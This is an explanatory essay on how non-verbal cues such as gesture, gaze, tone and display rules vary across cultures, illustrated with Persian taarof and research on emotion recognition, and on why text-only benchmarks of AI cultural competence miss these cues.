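# Non-verbal cues in cultural communication and the limits of text-only tests of AI cultural competence

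## What does communication carry besides words?

Non-verbal cues carry meaning between people without words. They include gestures, facial expressions, glances, posture, distance, touch, tone of voice and silence. People use them to show respect, refusal, warmth or offence, and learn many of them from the community they grow up in. Researchers now test whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave appropriately in different cultures, but most of these tests use only written text, so a system receives a non-verbal cue only if someone has put it into words.

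*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxi ride in Iran as a scene in TaarofBench, a written test of AI systems. At the end of the ride, the driver says, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian passenger would take the offer as a ritual courtesy and insist on paying. Yet a driver who truly wanted to give the ride away could use the same sentence, so the passenger has to work out what the driver means from something other than the words.

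The courtesy is an instance of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often do not mean offers, refusals and compliments literally. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof* quotes the anthropologist William Beeman's definition of it as "the active, ritualized realization of differential status in interaction." Taarof is partly a matter of word choice. Persian has a neutral verb for "to give", *dādan*, but polite speakers describe their own giving as "offering" (*taqdim kardan*) and the other person's as "doing a favour" (*lotf kardan*). *How Ta’ārof works* (Ghaderi, 2025) lists a stock phrase that plays down the value of a gift or service by telling the recipient, literally, that it is unworthy and already theirs. The other part of taarof is conduct, such as letting someone else go first through a doorway or giving a guest the place of honour.

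According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, it is often hard to tell genuine offers from insincere ones because Iranians also value real generosity highly. Evason, in *Iranian Culture*, a guide for Australians, warns that Iranians can get into difficulty when a foreigner accepts a token offer that they cannot afford to honour. Refusing can also be a mistake. In another TaarofBench scene, an employee brings a traditional tea from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who could seem disrespectful by declining.

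The passenger can infer a good deal from the situation. Drivers live on fares, and strangers seldom give each other free rides, so insisting on paying is a sensible first response whatever the driver's tone of voice. Deciding whether to keep insisting is harder once the driver has refused the money again.

### The kinds of non-verbal cue

Some gestures, called emblems, have a fixed meaning within a community and work without speech, such as the thumbs up that many English speakers use for approval. Other gestures accompany speech and make little sense without it, as when someone giving directions traces the shape of a road with their hands. These can also carry social meaning. *Gestures are modulated by social context* (2023) compared Catalan and Korean speakers and found that people gesture less when they talk to someone of higher status. *Multimodal manifestation of ta’ârof in Persian*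 examines greetings between the host of an Iranian talk show and his guests. The speakers touched their own bodies, touched each other and pointed to lower their own standing and raise the other person's, much as Persian's polite verbs do.

The face and eyes supply further cues. A smile can soften a refusal, and a speaker who looks away while making an offer may seem half-hearted. Posture and distance show how people relate to each other. William Beeman's *Language, Status, and Power in Iran* describes two close friends talking in private. When a third person walks in, they change the topic and may also change their body positions and the volume of their voices. Touch has rules too, and Evason advises men in Iran to wait for a woman to offer her hand before shaking it.

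Paralinguistic cues are cues in the voice, such as pitch, loudness, speed and voice quality. In *The Intonation of Ta'arof in Persian*, Razavi and Modarresi Ghavami (2023) measured the pitch of 29 taarof expressions in an Iranian television series. They compared four uses of one expression, *qorbunet beram* ("may I be sacrificed for you"), and found that its intonation changed with the situation and the speakers' relationship, even though the words stayed the same. The material is scripted speech from a single series. It shows that actors vary the intonation of these phrases, but not how much an ordinary listener gets from the variation.

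Pauses and timing also carry meaning. An immediate "yes" and a "yes" after two seconds of silence look the same in writing. Razavi and Modarresi Ghavami also describe earlier work on 20 Catalan speakers, who paused more and spoke more softly in formal situations.

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed a classification in 1969, in *The Repertoire of Nonverbal Behavior*, that researchers still use. It has five categories:

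- emblems
- illustrators, the gestures that accompany speech
- affect displays, mostly facial expressions of emotion
- regulators, such as the nods and glances by which people manage whose turn it is to speak
- adaptors, habits like scratching or fidgeting, which people seldom intend as messages

The last category is a useful warning against treating every movement as a message, which leads observers to find meanings nobody intended. The scheme covers only the face and body, so tone of voice and pauses need separate treatment. Sign languages are full languages with their own vocabulary and grammar, so their signs do not count as non-verbal cues.

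### What a cue does to the words

A cue can replace words, as when the taxi driver silently waves the banknotes away. It can reinforce them, as when he says "be my guest" and lays a hand on his chest. It can qualify them, so the sentence seems weaker or less certain than it looks in print, perhaps because he hesitates first and his voice is flat. It can also contradict them, as when he makes the offer with his palm already out for the fare.

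Qualification matters most for taarof, and the best-known study of something like it concerns American students. *Ostensible Invitations* (Isaacs and Clark, 1990) examines invitations that both people know the speaker does not expect the other to accept. In one example, Ross calls Cathy to cancel an evening of studying because he is going out with friends. He asks, "Do you want to come?" and she says she'll pass. Ross has not lied, since he expects her to see through the invitation. If she had asked whether he meant it, neither "yes" nor "no" would have been quite honest, because he did want her company, but not that night. If many taarof offers work the same way, the driver may have no single true intention for a listener to find in his face. The cues help the two people agree on how to treat the offer.

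Isaacs and Clark found seven features that mark insincere invitations. Six concern the situation or the wording, such as vague arrangements ("let's do lunch sometime"). The seventh is delivery, meaning pauses, averted gaze, mumbling, posture and intonation. They compared 72 insincere invitations with 72 genuine ones and reported odd delivery in 61% of the insincere and 1% of the genuine. Their appendix gives a lower count for the insincere invitations, 34 of 72, or 47%. The gap is wide by either count, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Students supplied nearly all the examples from memory, they already knew which invitations they considered insincere, and the researchers counted only the cues the students mentioned. Pauses made up 21 of the 34 cases and averted gaze just one, which may reflect what people remember more than what they do.

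Wording and situation may reveal less about whether an invitation is sincere in Persian than in English. English speakers who do not mean an invitation usually drop it after the first refusal. In Isaacs and Clark's collection, inviters did this in 32 of 39 insincere cases, compared with 6 of 23 genuine ones. Dastpak and Mollaei (2011), in *A Comparative Study of Ostensible Invitations in English and Persian*, applied the same scheme to invitations that Iranian students recalled. The inviters kept insisting after a refusal or hesitation in 72 of 84 genuine cases, but also in 52 of 74 insincere ones. Persistence is therefore a much weaker sign of sincerity in the Iranian data than in the American data. Dastpak and Mollaei's tables contain slips, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

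Other researchers disagree about how far the English features apply to Persian. Salmani Nodoushan (2006), in *A sociopragmatic comparative study of ostensible invitations in English and Farsi*, drew on a far larger collection, with more than 1,100 invitations from field observers alone, and concluded that the features do distinguish ritual from genuine invitations in Persian. Babai Shishavan (2016), in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, found that the features may not always distinguish ritual from genuine refusals. Delivery might help settle the question, but Dastpak and Mollaei left out non-verbal signals. They judged that analysing these would have required video, and they had only sound recordings and conversations written down afterwards.

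In a more direct test, Chu et al. filmed people answering questions directly, indirectly or with a lie, then asked others to sort the clips by type of reply. Seeing the speakers' non-verbal behaviour made viewers better at identifying indirect replies and more confident in their choices. Head tilts were among the most reliable signs, along with words of uncertainty and discourse markers such as "well". Words and body language both contributed, which is a more modest conclusion than the popular one about non-verbal communication.

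### The claim that 93% of meaning is non-verbal

The widely repeated rule that words carry 7% of a message, tone of voice 38% and body language 55% is based on experiments about something much narrower. The psychologist Albert Mehrabian published them in two 1967 papers, one with Morton Wiener and one with Susan Ferris. University textbooks still teach the rule, including Toronto Metropolitan University's *Group Work Theories*.

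In the first, participants judged a speaker who said single words. Some were positive ("thanks"), some neutral ("maybe") and some negative, as the Donders Institute's *This is why “93% of communication is nonverbal” is a myth* recounts, and the tone of voice could match the word or clash with it. The second experiment set tone of voice against facial expression. Participants judged how much the speaker seemed to like the person addressed. Mehrabian then combined the two results in one equation:

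judged liking = 0.07 × words + 0.38 × tone of voice + 0.55 × facial expression

The last two weights add up to 0.93. The weights describe how strongly each input affected one particular rating, not its share of a message's content. Neither experiment varied words, tone and face together, so the three weights combine results from two separate comparisons. Words also had very little chance to matter, since a lone "maybe" conveys hardly any content. A teaching handout from Florida International University likewise objects that one-word messages in a laboratory do not warrant a conclusion about all communication. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Nonverbal Communication* adds that the participants were 17 women, that nobody has replicated the results, and that they apply only to judgements of liking when the cues conflict.

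Mehrabian himself has rejected the popular reading. FEMA, the US disaster-relief agency, reproduces a statement from him in *Non-verbal Communication Statistics Wrong*. In it he calls the reading "absurd" and gives the example of telling someone which drawer an eraser is in, because tone of voice and facial expression could not convey 93% of that message. On his website, which Big Think quotes, he limits the equations to the communication of feelings and attitudes.

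The part of the experiments that holds up is still relevant to the taxi example. When a single word conveyed one attitude and the speaker's voice or face conveyed another, participants gave more weight to the voice and face. The driver's offer is partly a message about attitude, so these cues may matter a great deal. When he states the fare or names the street, the words carry nearly all the meaning, so no single percentage could apply to both cases.

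### Tests, models and cultural competence

A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A modality is a form of input or output, such as text, image, video or sound. In a text-only benchmark, the questions and answers are all written.

The type of model determines how much of the taxi scene it can receive. A text-only language model receives the driver's sentence and any description the test's author has added. A vision-language model also takes images, so it could pick up the driver's expression or the position of his hand from a photograph. A video-language model takes a series of frames, which adds movement and order, such as whether he reached for the money before or after he spoke. An audio-language model takes the sound directly, including its pitch, loudness and pauses. In another common arrangement, one program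 turns the speech into a written transcript and passes it to a language model, which then works from the same sentence a reader would see. Many current systems accept several modalities, but a benchmark that supplies only text tests only one of them.

Such a test should measure cultural competence, the ability to interpret and act appropriately in a given cultural setting, rather than knowledge of facts about a culture. A system could define taarof and translate its stock phrases without being competent. It would show competence by advising the passenger appropriately on what to say and recognizing when a second or third refusal from the driver had become sincere.

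The same difference appears among people. A traveller can learn from a guidebook that Iranians are expected to decline an offer at first, and then apply this to the colleague with the special tea. General good manners are not enough. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that replies which a standard politeness classifier rated as polite often broke the norms of taarof. They point out that Persian speakers acquire the skill through years of immersion and social feedback, with little formal instruction. A child who learns this way hears the speaker's tone of voice, sees their gestures, and finds out from the reaction whether a refusal was right.

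## How much do non-verbal cues differ between cultures?

How much non-verbal cues differ between cultures depends on the cue. People from societies that have almost no contact with each other hear laughter as amusement, while a Bulgarian's head movement for "yes" can look like "no" to a visitor from elsewhere in Europe. Most cues fall between these two cases. Psychologists have studied facial expressions of emotion far more than any other cue, but still disagree about what the results mean.

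### Recognizing emotions in faces

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a famous early test of whether expressions are universal. Researchers asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognized these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans recognized expressions posed by Americans. Many psychologists concluded that six "basic emotions" (anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness) have the same facial signals everywhere.

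*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) pooled the results of many such experiments. People recognized emotions across cultures more often than chance would predict, but they were more accurate when the person showing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. Psychologists call this the in-group advantage. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who doubts that expressions are universal, gives the figures in *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page of notes to her book *How Emotions Are Made*. The analysis covered 87 articles and more than 22,000 people. On average, they chose the expected emotion for posed photographs just under 80% of the time when the person pictured was from their own culture, and 68% of the time when the person was from another.

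The gap was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country, which suggests that people learn part of the skill. According to the dialect theory, members of a community gradually develop small habits of expression, much like a regional accent, and outsiders miss some of them. *Vocal communication across cultures* points out that such differences must have a limit, since a frown will probably never serve as a smile. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* mentions that people may also try harder when they judge members of their own group, which could contribute to the gap.

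Some of the in-group advantage may come from how researchers designed their experiments. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) showed short silent videos of Dutch and Chinese people to 1,500 Dutch and Chinese adults, who chose among eight emotions. The people in the videos had posed each emotion and had also talked about an event that made them feel it. Dutch viewers beat Chinese viewers by about 5 percentage points on posed Dutch expressions and by about 2 points on posed Chinese ones, whereas a general in-group advantage would have put Chinese viewers ahead on the Chinese expressions. Both groups also found the posed Chinese expressions easier. The differences were smaller for unposed expressions.

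A researcher who tested only the Chinese viewers would have seen them do better with Chinese faces and wrongly credited this to an in-group advantage. One comparison of two countries cannot overturn a review of 87 articles, but it is a reason to doubt the exact size of the 12-point gap. Cong and colleagues also suggest that the answer format may have helped the Dutch viewers, because the task allowed only one answer and East Asian viewers more often see several emotions in one face.

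Viewers from different cultures also rely on different parts of the face. In 2009, Jack and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Western and East Asian viewers as they named posed expressions. The East Asian viewers looked more at the eyes and did less well on fear and disgust. Jack and colleagues concluded that these standard expressions are not universal signals. Discover's *Emotions are Still Universal*, which describes the study, questions that conclusion, and the East Asian viewers did indeed have difficulty with only two of the seven categories.

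Other experiments support the finding about eyes and mouths. *Cultural background modulates how we look at other persons' gaze* (Senju, Vernetti and colleagues, 2013) found that British adults looked more at the mouths of animated faces, while Japanese adults looked mainly at the eyes. *Cultural Differences in Emoticon Perception* (Yamamoto, Kawahara and Kret, 2020) varied the eyes and mouths of emoticons separately and found that Japanese participants gave more weight to the eyes and Dutch participants to the mouth. An emoticon with sad eyes and a smiling mouth may therefore look cheerful to a Dutch viewer and unhappy to a Japanese one.

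### Inferring a feeling from a face

Naming a posed expression is much easier than working out what someone feels when they are not posing. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether people make the expected faces when they feel an emotion. In the largest analysis it cites, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in only about 22% of emotional episodes, with a range from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the smile with raised cheeks and wrinkled eyes that psychologists associate with genuine happiness, and all eight did so during a social interaction.

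The same facial expression can also accompany different mental states. People scowl when they are angry, confused or concentrating. Western researchers treat a wide-eyed, gasping face as the expression of fear, but Barrett and colleagues cite work in which Maori people in New Zealand and Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably interpreted it as a threat or as anger.

Expressions are more alike across cultures when people pose them. In *The expression of awe*, students from China, India, South Korea, Japan and the United States imagined suddenly coming upon a huge waterfall and expressed what they would feel. Their expressions shared 63% of their elements, such as raised eyebrows and an open mouth. Barrett and colleagues argue that poses like these show what people believe an emotion looks like, and that such beliefs may partly be stereotypes. A test built from photographs of actors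 would have the same weakness.

Universalists explain these findings by arguing that each basic emotion has a typical expression, which circumstances and culture modify. Constructionists argue instead that people learn emotion categories from their culture and use them, along with the situation, to interpret a face. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* favours the constructionist account. Its two studies produced little evidence that the Hadza, a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania, see the supposedly universal emotions in faces.

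Universalists reply that their critics are attacking a claim that no serious researcher makes. The Paul Ekman Group objects that Darwin called only a specific set of expressions universal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* summarizes a commentary by Tracy and other psychologists, who add that most scientists consider expressions meaningful without expecting them to match six emotions one-to-one. They would measure the voice, head and body along with the face. On that view, the 22% figure shows mainly that researchers have studied only part of a larger pattern. Constructionists can answer that a theory becomes hard to test if every missing or unexpected expression counts as a modification of the typical one.

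The two sides disagree less about whether people make similar faces in similar situations. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, describe an analysis of six million public videos from 144 countries. One neural network labelled 16 kinds of facial expression, and others identified the context, such as a wedding, a practical joke or a firework display. The researchers compared the links between expressions and contexts across 12 world regions and found that 70% of the links were shared and up to 30% varied, with neighbouring regions generally more alike than distant ones.

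Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 clips to train the first network. Barrett objected that the raters all came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl", so the network may have learned their beliefs. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper before publication, warned against drawing conclusions about what any particular expression means. Cowen agreed that facial movements do not reveal what somebody feels. A constructionist can accept that people everywhere make similar faces at fireworks, because the disagreement is about whether the face identifies the feeling.

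A later project used judges from more places, with more than 13,000 people taking part in the United States, China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa and Venezuela, according to Hume AI's *Publication in iScience*. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports 28 patterns of facial movement with a distinct meaning in at least one country or language. For 12 of the patterns, including those for anger, joy and pain, people in all six countries chose directly equivalent words. Four more were close matches. For example, people in some countries associated one expression with contemplation, while people in others associated it with doubt.

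### Display rules

Display rules are norms about which feelings to show, exaggerate, mask or hide in a given situation. A waiter who smiles at a rude customer is following one. Universalists use display rules to explain why people who share an emotion and its typical expression can still look different in public. Because of these rules, an observer can learn more from an expression about what the situation requires than about what the person feels.

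Cultures may differ in how strongly people express emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examines 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotionally evocative videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. The facial movements that went with each kind of experience were broadly similar across cultures, but many differed in intensity in Japan. An observer used to one level of expressiveness could therefore mistake a moderate reaction for indifference, or an ordinary one for strong emotion.

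Display rules also make the Iranian taxi driver's offer harder to interpret. A driver who makes a ritual offer has good reason to look generous. His smile shows that he is being polite, so it is weak evidence that he wants to give the ride away. A passenger would learn more if the driver departed from the usual performance, but would have to know that performance to recognize the difference.

### Emotion in the voice

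Laughs, screams, sighs and other sounds without words are a good test of cultural differences because they do not depend on a shared language. *Universal vocal signals of emotion* (Sauter, Eisner and colleagues, 2009) compared 25 British listeners with 29 Himba, members of a semi-nomadic herding people in northern Namibia who had no contact with Western culture. Each participant heard a short story about someone in an emotional situation, then two sounds made by English speakers, and chose the sound that the person in the story would make. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

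The British listeners did better than chance for all nine emotions. The Himba did so for amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, but not for achievement, relief or sensual pleasure. In *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2010) then reported that Western and Himba participants could recognize each other's basic emotions. Most positive emotions seemed to have local signals. The researchers suggest that these sounds help build bonds within a group, so people may have less reason to share them with outsiders.

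The result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) played similar sounds to 24 Himba and 24 American listeners and asked them to name the emotion themselves, without a story or a choice of sounds. Both groups did best with laughter, which 79% of Himba answers and 69% of American answers identified as amusement or something close to it. For most of the other sounds, Himba answers matched the intended emotion less than 5% of the time. However, they often matched whether the sound was pleasant or unpleasant, doing so 50% of the time, against 75% for the Americans.

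Gendron and colleagues see this as evidence against universal recognition. They think the stories and limited choices in the earlier experiment supplied much of the meaning. But their method may have put the Himba at a disadvantage. The Himba gave answers that were not about a mental state on 69% of trials, compared with 12% for the Americans. The Himba often named the action itself, such as "scream", but a person who gives that answer may still understand that the screamer is afraid. Laughter was the only sound that both groups identified reliably under both methods.

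*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies of vocal emotion, including emotion in ordinary speech, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognized many positive and negative emotions across cultures better than chance, but they did better within their own culture, and the gap grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener. Recognizing emotion in both American and British voices is therefore a fairly easy test for an AI system, because the two cultures are close.

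These studies measure how well people recognize feelings such as anger and relief. None of them tested whether an outsider can hear that a Persian offer is a formality. That may well be harder, because the speaker is using a conventional tone for a purpose specific to the culture and may not feel any strong emotion.

### Gaze, distance and gestures

A common generalization is that people in East Asia avoid eye contact. In *Gaze behavior in face-to-face interaction*, Hessels, Iwabuchi and colleagues (2025) tested this by having Japanese and Dutch participants wear eye trackers while they talked and worked on tasks together. The Japanese participants looked less at their partners' faces in every situation. They also pointed less and kept their hands under the table for longer. When they did point or handle something, they coordinated their gaze with their hands much as the Dutch participants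 did.

However, Haensel, Smith and Senju found more mutual gaze between East Asian pairs than between Western pairs when both partners wore eye trackers. In both groups, people looked at faces more while listening than while speaking. "East Asians avoid eye contact" is therefore a poor rule for a model to learn, and a test that rewarded it would reward a stereotype. The setting also matters. Senju and colleagues' Japanese participants looked mainly at the eyes of animated faces, but in that setting there was no risk of offending anyone by staring.

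The anthropologist Edward Hall divided cultures into "contact" cultures, whose members prefer to stand close, and "noncontact" cultures, whose members prefer more space. Sicorello, Stevanov and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of gaze on personal space*, note that people in East Asian cultures keep larger distances than Europeans or Americans do. But experimenters usually ask participants to maintain eye contact while they measure the distance. People who find this uncomfortable might step back, so the measured differences could partly reflect differences in comfort with eye contact.

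Emblems and other conventional signals can differ much more sharply. Bulgarians traditionally shake their heads for "yes" and nod for "no", which reverses the usual meaning in most of Europe. A quick raise of the eyebrows means "yes" to Samoans and several other peoples in the Pacific, as Barrett and colleagues recount from earlier fieldwork. Europeans and Americans use it to greet friends, while in Japan it is impolite for adults to greet one another this way.

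An outsider can often make a reasonable guess at what a scream or a smile means, but a convention of this kind is more like a word, and someone who has not learned it may be unable to work out its meaning from the movement. Someone who knows a different convention may be confidently wrong, which is worse, because misreading a "no" can reverse the outcome of a conversation.

### Differences within countries

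National averages hide a lot of variation. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports "massive individual differences" in emotional experience, as well as broad similarities between cultures. Groups within a country can also differ. In *Cultural in-group advantage*, 72 African American students, 102 European American students, and 60 international students from Africa and Europe judged American faces and voices. They sometimes did better with expressions from their own cultural group, but an advantage for their own race was less common.

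It can be hard to establish even a difference that many people would expect, such as men and women keeping different distances from others. Sicorello and colleagues cite a review of studies up to 1982 in which 25% found a gender difference, 26% found none and 49% were inconclusive. Men are taller on average, and height affects distance, so height may explain some of the apparent gender differences.

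The ratio of variation between countries to variation within them differs widely from study to study. Cong and colleagues' statistics imply that nationality explained only about 2% of the variation in overall accuracy among their Dutch and Chinese viewers, with the rest lying between people of the same nationality. In Gendron and colleagues' naming task, cultural group accounted for 76% of the variation between American and Himba listeners. The groups in that study were much further apart, and the task also picked up differences in how they habitually described what they heard. A person's country may therefore predict how they would describe an emotion in their own words much better than it predicts how well they recognize one from a list.

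### Which cues a cultural test most needs to cover

Laughter, screams and posed faces showing basic emotions can test whether a model perceives a cue at all. They are a poor test of cultural competence, because a model that learned from a single culture could do quite well on them. The strongest candidates for a cultural test are emblems and head movements whose meaning changes or reverses between places. Their local meanings are clear, so a model that applies the wrong convention will make a visible mistake.

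Cues that people use to follow social norms, including polite smiles, restrained expressions, gaze and distance, should come next. Their correct interpretation depends on who is present and what the occasion calls for, so a test limited to identifying emotions would be inadequate. The taxi passenger, for example, has to decide whether to offer the money again, whatever emotion the driver feels.

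## Do some cultures leave more to tone and gesture than others?

If people in some cultures put less of their meaning into words, a text-only test misses more of what they communicate. The best-known version of this idea comes from the American anthropologist Edward Hall, who in *Beyond Culture* (1976) called a message high-context when most of its information lies in the setting or in what people already know, and low-context when the words carry most of it. Hall and Hall's *Understanding Cultural Differences* repeats his example of twins who grew up together and can communicate in fewer words than two lawyers in a courtroom.

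Hall also used the terms to describe whole cultures. According to *From Class to Culture* (Oliver, 2016), Hall counted Japanese, Chinese and American Indian cultures as high-context and American, German and Scandinavian cultures as low-context. He thought people who are closely involved with each other share so much information that they can leave most of it unsaid, while people in more individualistic societies have to spell things out.

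Context in this sense differs from non-verbal cues. An Iranian taxi passenger who knows that drivers offer free rides out of politeness has the relevant context before the driver speaks. A language model can learn that custom from books, and a test's author can describe the setting in a sentence. A text-only test could therefore work quite well for a high-context culture. It would miss more than it would for other cultures only if people there also conveyed more through the voice and body, or paid more attention to those cues.

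### The basis for Hall's distinction

Hall drew heavily on his working life. According to Oliver, Hall worked with Navajo and Hopi people, African Americans and Micronesians, often as a supervisor, and held a post at the US State Department's Foreign Service Institute in the early 1950s. He wrote his main books for general readers and gave few details of his methods. His examples explain the distinction well, but they do not measure how much any culture relies on context.

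The British sociologist Basil Bernstein had described something similar more than a decade earlier. Speakers using his "restricted code" share so many assumptions that they can keep their sentences short and simple, while speakers using his "elaborated code" make their meaning explicit. Bernstein linked the codes to social class and to particular groups, such as combat units and teenage friends, so he expected to find both in the same country. Hall cited Bernstein's work, but it is unclear how much he took from it.

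Class, region and gender play almost no part in Hall's account, and he usually equated cultures with nations. In 1968, a commentator on one of his articles asked for fewer "undifferentiated" Americans, Arabs and Greeks. Hall recognized that individuals vary their style, and noted that Japanese people sometimes switch to a pointedly low-context one. This variation makes a single label for Japan less useful.

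Later researchers turned his examples into rankings of countries. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond culture or beyond control?*, reviewed the studies that used these rankings and concluded that most relied on inadequate evidence. The studies' findings were mixed and often contradictory. These problems make a country's ranking hard to trust, though particular groups may still differ in how much attention they pay to a speaker's voice.

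### When words and tone conflict

Psychologists have tested this with a version of the Stroop task. In the original task, people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue, because they cannot help reading the word. In the spoken version, listeners hear words with pleasant or unpleasant meanings, spoken in a pleasant or unpleasant tone. The Japanese recordings included *arigatai* ("grateful") and *zurui* ("sly"), and speakers said each word in a smooth, round voice and in a harsh, constricted one.

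Listeners press a button to judge either a word's meaning or its tone while ignoring the other. The researchers compare response times for words whose meaning and tone match with times for words whose meaning and tone clash. The extra time on clashing words, called interference, shows how hard it was for listeners to ignore the part they weren't judging.

*Word and voice* (Kitayama and Ishii, 2002) gave the task to Japanese speakers in two experiments and English speakers in a third. A clashing meaning interfered with judgements of tone more in English than in Japanese, while a clashing tone interfered with judgements of meaning more in Japanese. The meanings and tones were about equally extreme in both languages, so more extreme tones in Japanese do not explain the result.

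The difference could still have come from the languages. Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama (2003), in *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone*, addressed this by adding Tagalog-English bilinguals in the Philippines. Americans again found meaning harder to ignore than tone, while Japanese participants found tone harder to ignore. The Filipino participants had more trouble ignoring tone in both languages, which points to culture as the main cause.

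The effects are small in absolute terms. In *Interdependence modulates the brain response to word-voice incongruity* (Ishii, Kobayashi and Kitayama, 2010), 43 Japanese adults judged the meaning of such words. A clashing tone slowed them by an average of 54 to 103 milliseconds, depending on their gender and what was on the screen, and they made errors on only 2.5% of trials. They noticed the tone but still understood the word. The task measures what people notice involuntarily, not what they would conclude from a harsh "thank you" in conversation.

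The exact size of the delay is uncertain because the clashing recordings were about 120 milliseconds longer on average than the matching ones, and timing started at the beginning of each word. Ishii and colleagues found the same general pattern after controlling for length. Comparisons between languages have a related weakness, because each group usually hears different recordings.

Nationality is only one influence on attention to tone, which can also vary widely within a country. In the same experiment, when the instructions included two simple drawings of faces, the delay nearly doubled for Japanese men, from 54 to 103 milliseconds, but did not clearly change for women. Ishii and colleagues also cite research in which Americans from Catholic backgrounds were more sensitive to tone than those from Protestant backgrounds, especially in informal settings.

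Other experiments mostly support this. In *Processing of Emotional Utterances* (Ishii and Kitayama, 2002), Japanese listeners heard an emotional word and then judged the meaning of a second word, spoken neutrally. They were faster when the first word's tone matched the second word's meaning, but the first word's meaning had no comparable effect. It did have an effect when the first word was spoken in a neutral tone, so Japanese listeners evidently use a word's meaning when its tone conveys little emotion. The experiment had no comparison group from another culture.

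Differences may appear early in life. *Take your word or tone for it?* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2021) tested 121 European American and 120 Chinese children aged four to nine and found that the Chinese children paid more spontaneous attention to vocal tone. But in *Semantics–Prosody Stroop Effect on English Emotion Word Processing in Chinese College Students*, students who heard English words were distracted more by meaning than by tone. The researchers suggest this may be because the happy and sad voices differed sharply in pitch and were easy to tell apart. Listening to a foreign language may also have changed what the students noticed.

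### When voice and face conflict

In a second group of experiments, the voice and face sometimes express different emotions. For *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Multisensory Perception of Emotion*, Tanaka, Koizumi and colleagues (2010) filmed Japanese and Dutch women saying neutral phrases such as "What is this?" in a happy or angry way. They then swapped some of the soundtracks, so that a happy face could have an angry voice. Japanese and Dutch participants judged the emotion in either the face or the voice while trying to ignore the other.

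When the faces were clear, participants in both groups judged them correctly almost regardless of the voice, with an average accuracy of 98%. The main exception was among Japanese participants, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 91% when a happy Japanese face was paired with an angry voice. Tanaka and colleagues compare this pairing to someone who hides their anger behind a smile but cannot keep it out of their voice. Japanese viewers may have learned to listen for anger in such cases.

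The researchers also ran a version with visual noise over the faces, which made faces and voices about equally hard to judge. On average, a clashing voice reduced accuracy on faces by 21 percentage points for Japanese participants and 12 for Dutch ones. A clashing face reduced accuracy on voices by 3 points for Japanese participants and 10 for Dutch ones. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that Japanese people are more attuned to the voice.

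The result looks different when the Japanese and Dutch speakers are separated. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the scores in the version with noise.

| Task | Speakers | Japanese participants | Dutch participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the face, ignore the voice | Japanese | 22 | 6 |
| Judge the face, ignore the voice | Dutch | 20 | 18 |
| Judge the voice, ignore the face | Japanese | 1 | 14 |
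| Judge the voice, ignore the face | Dutch | 5 | 6 |

The two groups differed a great deal with Japanese speakers and hardly at all with Dutch speakers. One likely reason is that Dutch participants found Japanese voices harder to interpret, so those voices distracted them less from the faces. Both groups recognized emotion better in voices from their own country when they heard the voice alone. Tanaka and colleagues agree that familiarity changes how people weigh faces and voices, but it may explain more of the difference between the groups than their main conclusion suggests.

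Chen, Chung-Fat-Yim and colleagues (2023) examined familiarity directly in *Cultural Background and Input Familiarity Influence Multisensory Emotion Perception*, with 30 Chinese and 29 American participants. They paired photographs of faces with spoken nonsense sentences, such as "They nestered the flugs", so that the words could not reveal the emotion. When the faces and voices came from the participants' own culture, the face influenced the Americans more and the voice influenced the Chinese participants more. When they came from the other culture, both groups relied more on the face, and the voice influenced the Chinese participants less than it had with material from their own culture. In *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals*, the same participants also balanced face and voice differently depending on which culture the material came from.

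A text-only test omits both the face and the voice, so these findings do not show that such a test is less complete for one group than for another. They matter more for tests that add only one of the two. A test with silent video, for example, would leave out the voice, which may be the cue that Chinese or Japanese people find most informative in a familiar speaker.

### Politeness in the voice and body

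The experiments above concern listeners. Speakers could also differ in how much they convey through non-verbal cues, and researchers have studied this most closely for deference in Korean and Japanese.

Korean speakers use a register called *contaymal* ("respect speech") with elders, superiors and adult strangers, and *panmal* ("half speech") with close friends. The verb endings differ, so a Korean transcript often shows a relationship that an English one would leave out. Japanese also marks respect in its grammar, even though Hall considered Japan high-context. Text may therefore convey more about relationships in Korean and Japanese than in English.

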